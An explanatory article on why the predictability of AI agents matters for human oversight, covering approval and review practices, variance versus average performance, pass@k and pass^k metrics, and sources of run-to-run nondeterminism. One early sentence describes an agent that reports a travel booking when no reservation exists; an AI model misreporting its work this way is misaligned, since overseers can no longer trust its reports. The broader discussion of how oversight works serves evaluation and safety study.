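# Predictability of AI agent behaviour as a condition for oversight and safe deployment

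## What it means for an agent to be predictable

An AI agent is predictable to the extent that the people responsible for it can say in advance, within stated bounds, what it will do, how long it will take and what it will cost. Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, and engineers test and supervise it on that assumption. An agent built on a language model may take different actions on a second attempt at the same task, cost twice as much and reach a different result. It is an open question how much this variation should worry an overseer who already knows the agent's average success rate.

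An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives an instruction, picks an action (such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file), reads the result, and picks the next action, until it stops. Definitions differ slightly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the AI company's own usage data, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also requires that the system plan for itself, which excludes a program that only completes the line a developer is typing. Software engineering is the largest use so far, with nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data. A later Anthropic report noted that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

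A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to testing, calls this a "trial" and distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of outputs and tool calls, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent that books travel may report a booking when the airline's database holds no reservation. Two runs can also reach the same outcome but differ in every step. The guide adds that testing an agent means testing the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. Changing either the model or the harness can therefore increase or reduce the variation between runs.

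### How people oversee agents

The overseer is the person or team who approves, monitors, interrupts or reviews what an agent does. Approval is the most literal form of oversight: the agent pauses before an action, and a person allows or refuses it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that humans cannot approve each action once the chains of actions grow long. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and click yes without looking. Approving a plan instead of each step takes less attention, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, notes that someone who has seen only the plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command.

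Other overseers let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's usage data, newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, although the interruption rate doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

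Review after the fact means reading the finished code, document or record of transactions. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some took shortcuts in this review, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so the sample reflects only a small part of the industry. The developers also did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do.

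Such limits can withhold tools, block network access or cap spending. One version is the security principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its current task needs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which routine work proceeds within declared limits, while unusual behaviour or accumulating cost can trigger human review.

All of these methods depend on expectations about how the agent will behave. A reviewer has to estimate how much work will arrive in order to set aside time for it. Someone who caps a run at ten dollars needs to know roughly what a good run costs, or the cap will either cut off good runs or be too high to stop anything. The Singapore government's framework for agents, which the *Singapore Consensus* summarises, lists "outlier behaviour" among the occasions for human approval, and identifying an outlier requires knowing the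 agent's normal range of behaviour.

### Three senses of "predictable"

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and applies the term to both correct and incorrect results. This definition could cover at least three properties, which often but not always occur together.

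One form of predictability is consistency, which means that repeated runs of the same task are similar in result, actions, time or cost. A tester can measure it without anyone having to predict the agent's behaviour, for example by running the task twenty times and comparing the runs.

In another sense, an agent is predictable if an overseer can forecast how a run will go, even where runs differ. This depends on the forecaster as well as the agent. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average performance of 62.5% but differ in how well a passenger can predict their failures. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who checks the map or the weather can tell which journeys to avoid. For two of the six, no simple rule based on fog and bends identifies the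 bad journeys.

Zhou and colleagues define the unpredictability of a system as the smallest average error that any forecaster from a chosen family can reach, where the family might be "all simple rules that use two facts about the journey". One way to measure the error is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. If a system succeeds 70% of the time and nothing distinguishes the successes beforehand, the best forecast is 0.7 every time, and its average error is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. A system that always succeeds scores 0, and so does one that always fails, because the forecaster can predict either outcome with certainty.

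Their example of the always-failing kind is a program that sends every customer complaint to a wrong department: useless, and perfectly predictable. (They compare it with a program that picks one of five departments at random, and put the chance of correctly forecasting whether it gets a complaint right at only 20%. That looks like a slip. A forecaster who bet on an error every time would be right in 80% of cases.)

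In the remaining sense, an agent is predictable if its behaviour stays within known bounds, such as never spending more than five dollars or never writing outside one folder. This requires neither consistent behaviour nor a good forecast, because a program outside the agent can enforce the limit.

A fair die shows that the three are distinct. Its throws have no consistency, and nobody can predict the next one. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) uses the die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little observation, so observing more reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, so it remains even for someone who knows everything about how a die works. The distribution of throws is still predictable, and a casino needs only that to stay in business. In 600 throws, about 100 will be sixes, the count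 will fall between 82 and 118 about 95% of the time, and no throw will give a seven.

Comparing an agent to a die makes the agent look more predictable than it is, for two reasons. First, a die's probabilities are fixed by its shape, whereas an overseer has to estimate an agent's from past runs, and a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task can change them. Second, a die has only six possible outcomes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures beforehand, because developers build agents to be flexible. When the range of possible behaviour is unknown, somebody has to set limits on what the agent can do.

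Overseers also cannot trust their own sense of having understood a system. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 people examples of a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its answers to new reviews and rate how predictable it felt. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse but their ratings did not fall. Explanations of the program's answers changed the ratings but not the accuracy of the predictions. The groups were small (25 people for each noise level) and the program was much simpler than an agent. Still, these results are a reason to measure predictability by comparing forecasts with outcomes instead of asking users how confident they feel.

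### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents, A and B, do the same kind of work, and a person has to review what they produce. Agent A's work takes 10 minutes to review every time. Agent B's takes 5 minutes in 90% of cases and 55 minutes in the other 10%. The mean review time is 10 minutes for both, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10, but only agent B's review times vary.

| Review time per task | Agent A | Agent B |
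|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Median | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99th percentile | 10 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Variance | 0 | 225 |
| Standard deviation | 0 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second moment | 100 | 325 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For B it is 0.9 × (5 − 10)² + 0.1 × (55 − 10)² = 225. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in minutes rather than squared minutes. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It has no units, so it can be used to compare a spread in minutes with, say, a spread in dollars.

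A percentile marks a position in the ranking. The median is the middle value, and the 99th percentile is the value that 99% of cases do not exceed. The tail is the small share of cases beyond some high percentile. Real tails can be much longer than B's. In Anthropic's data the median turn of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile had reached more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, some sixty times as long. (Those turns came from all sorts of users and tasks, so the gap is no measure of consistency.)

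The second moment is the average of the squared values, which for B is 0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 55² = 325. It equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Squaring gives the long cases much more weight. The 55-minute reviews are a tenth of B's tasks and a bit over half of the reviewing time, but they make up 93% of the second moment. How long work waits for a busy reviewer depends on the second moment.

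B's review times have a known bound of 55 minutes and are fairly easy to forecast in bulk. Forty tasks will take 400 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 × √40, or about 95 minutes, if long reviews occur independently of one another. The table doesn't show how predictable B is on a single task, because two quite different agents fit it. Perhaps one task in ten, say every task that touches the payment system, takes 55 minutes to review whenever anyone runs it. That agent is consistent, and an overseer who has spotted the rule can plan around it. Or perhaps any task has a one in ten chance of needing a long review, and no amount of study will show which ones will. The mean, variance and second moment are identical in the two cases, so only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them.

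Agent B is also quicker to review nine times out of ten, and a person with spare time in the day might well prefer it.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim about predictability is that people cannot oversee an agent they cannot predict. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) makes this claim: "Predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control of artificial intelligence". It argues that a person who does not foresee a malfunction will intervene too late. In its experiment, which used a task based on a lunar lander game, people predicted the AI's performance less well than that of other humans, and overrated their own predictions. This is evidence that AI is hard to predict, and it is a reasonable inference that this difficulty leads to a loss of control. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) goes further and concludes that unpredictability makes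 completely safe AI permanently impossible.

Whether predictability is a condition for oversight and safe deployment depends largely on what the word means. If it means consistency, the casino is a counterexample. If it means foreseeing every step, hardly anyone defends the claim. *Unpredictability of AI* allows that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. Zhou and colleagues, who call predictability an essential precondition for control, say that a car's passengers need to know only whether it will arrive safely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats unpredictability as a reason for oversight, because people have to supervise agents while they run if nobody can list the failures in advance. Anthropic similarly holds that overseers need only be in a position to intervene when it matters.

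These replies do not fully refute the strong claim. To intervene in time, an overseer needs either some warning or a limit on how much damage the agent can do before anyone reacts. If nobody can forecast an agent's failures and nobody has bounded its actions, its overseer can do little except clean up. This narrower claim is hard to deny, but it covers far fewer agents than the slogan implies.

In its weak form, the claim is only that spread carries information that the average lacks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues for it on the ground that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For review times, arithmetic is enough to establish the claim, since agents A and B have equal means but second moments of 100 and 325. The dispute is over whether knowing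 the spread would change what an overseer does.

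## Whether variance matters once average capability is known

Variation between runs does not affect an agent's expected harm if the harms of separate runs add up, each failure does the same amount of harm, and no run takes attention that another needs. The expected harm of n runs is then n times the average harm of one, even when failures come in clusters.

Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times a month, and each run costs $2 on average with a standard deviation of $2. The expected monthly bill is $20,000. If the costs of the runs vary independently, the bill's standard deviation is $2 × √10,000 = $200, or 1% of the expected bill. Making every run cost exactly $2 would not reduce the expected bill.

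The argument also relies on two assumptions that are easier to overlook: that the overseer has to treat all tasks alike, and that the average is a known quantity and not an estimate. Real deployments break all of these conditions to some degree. (Where several agents' work waits for one reviewer, for instance, one long review delays the rest.)

### Harm that grows faster than the error

Suppose two agents post entries to a company's accounts. Agent C makes a $100 error on every run. Agent D makes a $1,000 error on one run in ten and none on the rest. Both average $100 of error per run, and if a dollar of error always does a dollar of harm, the company has no reason to prefer either.

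Harm might instead grow with the square of the error, perhaps because large errors take disproportionately long to trace and undo. If an error of x dollars does x²/100 dollars of harm, C still does $100 of harm per run, but D does an average of 0.1 × 1,000²/100 = $1,000. By Jensen's inequality, if the harm function h curves upward, the average harm is at least as large as the harm of the average error: E[h(X)] ≥ h(E[X]). The gap is roughly ½h″(μ)σ², where μ is the mean error, σ² its variance and h″ the curvature, and this formula is exact for a square function. D's variance is 90,000 and the curvature is 2/100, so the gap is $900, which is the whole difference in average harm between the two agents.

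Deadlines have a similar effect. A run that finishes ten minutes late does no harm if the schedule has half an hour of slack, but one that finishes two hours late may delay everyone who needs the result.

Variance can also reduce harm when harm rises less than proportionally with the size of an error. If every error triggers the same audit, whatever its size, then C causes an audit on every run and D on one run in ten, so D, the more variable agent, does a tenth of the harm. Judging whether variance is bad therefore requires knowing how harm depends on error size.

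Total harm is also more than the sum of the harms from each run when the inconsistency between runs is itself harmful. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. Each decision might be defensible alone, but customers in the same position get different answers, which can damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. The 60% approval rate doesn't reveal this inconsistency, since a policy that treated like cases alike could also approve 60% of requests.

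### Failures an overseer can avoid

Two agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks can fail in different ways. One might fail on the same fifth of the tasks every time, while the other has a one in five chance of failing on any task. Both have the same overall variance, p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when the success rate p is 80%. The first agent's variance is all between tasks, while the second's is all between runs of the same task.

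Rabanser and colleagues argue that this difference matters because a fixed, identifiable set of failures allows targeted debugging and guardrails. How much it matters depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the agent costs $1 per task and a person costs $10. An overseer who can recognise the fifth of tasks that the agent fails can give those to a person, and 100 tasks then cost 80 × 1 + 20 × 10 = $280. If the agent could fail on any task, the overseer can only give it all the tasks or none.

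| Cost of repairing one failure | Agent does all 100 tasks | A person does the difficult 20 | A person does all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $300 | $280 | $1,000 |
| $30 | $700 | $280 | $1,000 |
| $60 | $1,300 | $280 | $1,000 |

When repairs are cheap, knowing where the failures fall saves only $20 per 100 tasks, which might not cover the cost of finding out where they fall. When a repair costs $60, the agent with scattered failures is more expensive than having people do the work, while the agent with predictable failures still saves $720. When a repair costs $30, an agent that succeeds on only a third of the tasks would be as good as one that succeeds on 80% with scattered failures, provided that the overseer could recognise that third in advance. Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. The lower rows of the table support this, but the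 small saving in the top row is a reason not to make it a general rule.

Human review often makes an agent's failures easy to correct. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person checks the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US government centre for AI standards, states without qualification that an agent that fails on different tasks each run cannot be deployed reliably. That is about right where one failure can delete a production database, but too strong if a failure really costs only $30.

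All of this depends on someone recognising the difficult tasks beforehand. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which an AI system has correct answers at scattered points along a line of tasks and interpolates between them, so its error is small near a known point and large in the middle of a wide gap. A user who can't see the gaps needs to consider only the mean error, and should adopt the system exactly when that error is below what the user can tolerate. A user who can see the gaps gets some value even from a system that is too poor to use blindly, by relying on it only near the known points. Similarly, an agent that always fails on the same tasks saves an overseer no work if the overseer can't tell which tasks they are. It may even be worse than an agent with the same average success rate whose failures vary, because the same people suffer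 from its mistakes every time.

### Estimating the average

Even an overseer who cares only about the mean has to estimate it, and the variance determines how many runs that takes. Suppose a supplier updates the model behind an agent, and the overseer wants to know whether the mean cost per run has risen. The obvious method is to compare n runs from before the update with n from after it.

Let s be the standard deviation of the cost of a single run, and d the smallest rise worth detecting. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). To limit false alarms to a share a, the overseer reacts only when the difference exceeds z_a × s√(2/n), where z_a is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability a. To miss a real rise of d no more often than a share b, d has to lie a further z_b × s√(2/n) above that threshold. So d = (z_a + z_b)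 × s√(2/n), and solving for n gives the number of runs in each group:

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real rise (80% power), z_a is 1.645 and z_b is 0.842. If the rise to be detected is 10% of the mean, the formula reduces to about 1,237 times the square of the coefficient of variation.

| Coefficient of variation | Runs needed in each group | Days after the update, at 20 runs a day |
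|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | about 310 | 15 |
| 1.0 | about 1,240 | 62 |

With a coefficient of variation of 1.0, the overseer would confirm the rise two months late, by which time the supplier may have updated the model again. Large changes can be detected much sooner, because n falls with the square of d. If the mean cost doubled, about a dozen runs in each group would be enough even with that much variation. Some of the spread in live costs comes from differences between tasks. An overseer can remove it by running the same test tasks before and after each update, which leaves only the variation between runs of the same task.

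The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding-agent configurations ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from GitHub, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a single configuration's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Using a two-sided version of the formula, they calculated that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes 9 passes through the benchmark per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per agent. Most papers report a single pass, so a claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment whose scoring code gave results to three decimal places although nobody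 had repeated a run, and recommends repeated, independent runs before concluding that two agents differ.

Even a precise average may be an average over the wrong tasks. Gans compares an AI system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The spans average 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This is the inspection paradox, and 6.8 is the second moment of the spans (34) divided by their mean (5). Similarly, users can run into a system's weak areas more often than its benchmark score suggests. A benchmark that drew tasks in the proportions in which users bring them would remove this mismatch, so the analogy supports realistic benchmarks more than it supports reporting variance.

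### Whether capability makes the question redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that pursuing capability is enough to ensure reliability only in the limit of perfect accuracy. An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and it can be certain of success every time. They compare this to fairness in classifiers, where a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, but this fact is of little use to anyone whose classifier makes mistakes. They add that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

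This answer is only partly convincing. Measuring variance becomes redundant gradually as average success approaches 100%. The total variance to divide between tasks and runs, p(1 − p), falls from 0.16 at 80% success to about 0.01 at 99%. Harder benchmarks also don't make real work harder, such as handling an airline's refund requests. And the newest models in the study date from mid-2026, so the claim that models are far from perfect needs regular rechecking.

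In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a 1% rate of unpredictable failure is too high for autonomous work with high stakes, where they ask for success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 10,000 runs a month, an agent that is right 99% of the time fails a hundred times a month, while one that is right 99.999% of the time fails once every ten months. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a web page of the study's results, reliability made only small gains over 24 months of releases while accuracy climbed steadily. The essay acknowledges that extending the linear trend would still take agents to full reliability within three years. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the trend will continue, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. That expectation is reasonable, but they have not measured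 it.

Gans's model shows how quickly the redundancy could set in. It gives a perfect answer a value of 1 and not using the system a value of 0, and the results depend on the ratio of the error a user can tolerate to the system's mean error. At a ratio of 1, blind use is worth nothing and being able to see the gaps adds 0.34 per task. At a ratio of 2, blind use is worth 0.5 and seeing the gaps adds about 0.05. At 5, the figures are 0.8 and about 0.0005. Two features of the model limit how well it applies to agents. Very wide gaps are rare in it, so it probably understates the value of avoiding a rare disaster. The ratio also depends on stakes as well as skill, so it stays the same if an agent has a fifth of the error but people give it work in which they can tolerate only a fifth as much.

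The best field evidence for the objectors comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. This is what one would expect if more capable agents need less supervision. But Claude judged which tasks were difficult and whether they had succeeded, and the data do not show whether repeated runs became more alike over the same months. If they did, the figures would fit both sides' accounts. People may also have intervened less because they were watching less closely.

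Other findings in the same report fit the redundancy argument less well. The longest turns grew steadily from October 2025 to January 2026, without jumps when new models came out. If capability were all that mattered to overseers, one would expect a jump with each better model. Anthropic suggests that the growth may partly reflect experienced users' increasing trust, along with more ambitious tasks and product improvements. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common was to supply missing context or corrections (32%). The next was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), and an average success rate gives little information about those problems.

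Commentators have sometimes defended the importance of reliability with examples of something else. The *Fortune* column *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that booked a slot at a recycling centre without trouble but failed to research flights after 45 minutes of trying. These are two different tasks, so they show uneven capability rather than inconsistency between runs. The column also cites a chain of three medical AI tools that were 90%, 85% and 97% accurate separately but only 74% accurate together. The averages alone predict this result if the errors are independent, since 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.97 ≈ 0.74. They do not determine whether the tools fail on the same patients, so if the chain is right only when all three tools are, its accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 85%.

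The column also reports that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. Those ratios come from an early version of the study. In the final paper, Rabanser and colleagues thank readers for finding a mistake in an earlier calculation of outcome consistency, and describe the gains in reliability only as small.

### Where variety helps

For some tasks, people want an agent to do something different each time. Rabanser and colleagues themselves point out that a creative writing assistant that always produced the same story would be terrible at its job. An agent that tries several routes to a solution may also get past obstacles that would stop one with a fixed plan, and during training an agent has to explore to find better strategies.

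Variety can help even when answers are simply right or wrong. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. With different supporting software, DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of tasks at a temperature of 0 and 31.4% at 1.0. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at 0 and 0.2, although a change that small is a weak test.

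Extra attempts help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. The benchmark has automated tests for this. Without them, an overseer who picked one of the five attempts at random would be back to a 34.4% success rate, and one who read all five would have five times as much to review. DeepSWE-preview solved only 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts, which is the more relevant figure for someone who will run it once and use the result.

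In reply to the variety objection, Rabanser and colleagues say that the weight given to consistency should depend on the use. An automated software pipeline needs the same output for the same input, but a brainstorming tool does not, so its developers can leave consistency out of the score. This is sensible, but it means that nobody can rank agents by overall reliability without first saying what the agents are for. In a favourable review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, the reviewer criticises the paper for weighting its measures equally by default and giving users little guidance on choosing other weights. The reviewer suggests basing the weights on whether actions can be reversed, whether a person is watching and how much is at stake. The reviewer also asks whether some of the twelve measures rise and fall together, in which case the overall score would count the same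 property twice.

Much of the conflict between variety and predictability disappears because an overseer needs to predict only some properties of a system's output. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system that writes marketing speeches. Its users want original, even surprising text, but they need to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade its audience. A developer can also confine variety to one stage of the work. Rabanser and colleagues speculatively suggest agents that explore different strategies during development but follow one consistent plan once deployed.

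## Causes and measures of inconsistency between runs

Two runs of the same task can differ because the model picks its words at random, the arithmetic on the server changes with load, the environment has changed, the instruction allows more than one reading, or the agent adopts a different plan. One of these causes can trigger another. A different word early in a run can lead to a different search, so the agent works from different information for the rest of the run.

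### Random sampling and rounding errors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time, but in practice the text often differs between runs.

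*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

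Rounding causes these differences. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that the results vary mainly because a server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. The common explanation, that the parallel cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main reason, because the operations a model needs to produce text give the same result every time for the same set of requests. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so the result looks random to them. A tiny rounding difference can change the text when two tokens are almost equally probable.

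The engineers rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new operations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source serving software SGLang has since built on this method. Only whoever runs the server can make the change, so a company that rents a model over the internet depends on its supplier to make it.

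A change in one token can change the action an agent takes. Bjarnason and colleagues compared the full records of repeated coding runs and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. With DeepSWE-preview and a minimal harness, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 only delayed the median point of divergence from token 5 to token 56.

In one example, the agent had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, and then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run looked in only one file and put its patch in the wrong place. The "check" run searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

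Setting the temperature to 0 did not make benchmark scores steadier either. For Qwen3-32B with the minimal harness, the standard deviation of the score over ten passes was 0.7 percentage points at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.2 points at 0. Ten passes are too few to establish a real increase, but the standard deviation did not fall in any of the six pairings of model and harness.

### Separating the causes

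*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. The researchers used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. To find out why, they removed or added one cause of variation at a time and compared how many tasks an agent solved in all three of three runs.

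| Change | Agent | Average success | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random sampling, no rounding differences | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% |
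| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions, then two rounds of learning a plan from earlier runs | GPT-5 | 68.1% → 72.5% | 57.6% → 65.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 73.0% | 67.3% → 66.2% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 55.5% → 56.3% | 38.2% → 42.4% |

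Removing randomness from the model helped two small agents and harmed another, the Qwen agent. Plenty of variation remained: UI-TARS-1.5 had an average success rate of 29.0% but solved only 20.5% of tasks in every run. A model without random sampling or rounding differences has to respond identically to identical screenshots, so the remaining variation probably came from the computer, for example windows that opened at slightly different speeds. Having each agent write a plan once and reuse it in every run reversed most of the harm to the Qwen agent. Compared with ordinary random runs, reusing a plan made little difference, except for a modest gain with OpenCUA.

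Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude's score by 5.5 points, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's smaller drop could be due to chance. The comparison probably understates the effect, because one of the three runs counted as perturbed was an ordinary run.

Clearer instructions brought the largest gain, at least for GPT-5. The original instructions often allowed several reasonable readings, but the grading script accepted only one, so an agent that read them differently from run to run would pass some runs and fail others. However, the researchers consulted the grading script when they wrote the clearer versions, and average success also rose, so the tasks may simply have become easier. Help during the task worked even better. When a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure, for up to five retries, GPT-5 solved 63.2% of tasks in all three runs and Kimi 63.4%.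 When the agents learned only that they had failed, the figures were 55.7% and 49.6%. A real user would rarely know as much about the right answer as the simulated user did.

Plans were harder to stabilise. The researchers summarised what had gone well and badly in earlier runs and gave the agent a plan based on that summary. GPT-5 and Kimi became more consistent. Claude got worse after one round and recovered most of the loss after another. The researchers suspect that the summaries were incomplete because Claude often ran code, which changed things that the screenshots did not show. The method also needs someone to say which earlier runs succeeded.

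*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, attributes variation mainly to early decisions. A model's scores on the same task varied most when the work involved several applications, since each decision is another chance for runs to diverge. Some models scored equally badly every time. Doubao, for example, got 0.10 on an expense-claim task in all three runs.

These results don't show what percentage of the inconsistency each cause accounts for, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested randomness in the model only on small agents and the other causes only on large ones, and because the causes interact. The results make it unlikely that a supplier could fix inconsistency by making the model deterministic. Someone who deploys an agent can also get a better instruction much more easily than a different server.

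### Pass@k and pass^k

The two standard measures of success over repeated runs are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits code generation, where automated tests can identify a correct attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k for tasks that must succeed every time.

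Testers estimate both from n runs of each task, of which c succeed. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If c of the n runs succeed, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), because a group of k runs fails only if every run in it fails. If an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, pass^2 is 28/45 = 0.62 and pass@2 is 1 − 1/45 = 0.98. Testers then average these estimates over tasks.

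Averaging across tasks makes pass^k informative. Two agents, E and F, can both succeed 90% of the time even if E has a 90% chance on every task, while F always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | almost 1 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |

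An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of a benchmark's tasks in each of six passes but 32.7% at least once, so it solved partly different tasks each time. Later agents score higher but still vary between runs. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of product tasks that require several tool calls, Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three runs and 58.8% every time. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 83.0% and 57.6%.

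Pass^k mixes consistency with skill, since an agent that reliably fails has a pass^k of 0. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, therefore divides pass^k by average success. This ratio is the chance that an agent that has succeeded once on a task will also succeed in the next k − 1 runs. In the computer-use results, clearer instructions raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.85 for GPT-5. They also helped Kimi solve more tasks, but did not make it more consistent, as its ratio went from 0.70 to 0.69. Two rounds of learning a plan then raised Kimi's ratio to 0.75 while its average success barely changed. The ratio still depends partly on skill, because for an agent with the same success rate p on every task it equals p^(k−1), which rises with p.

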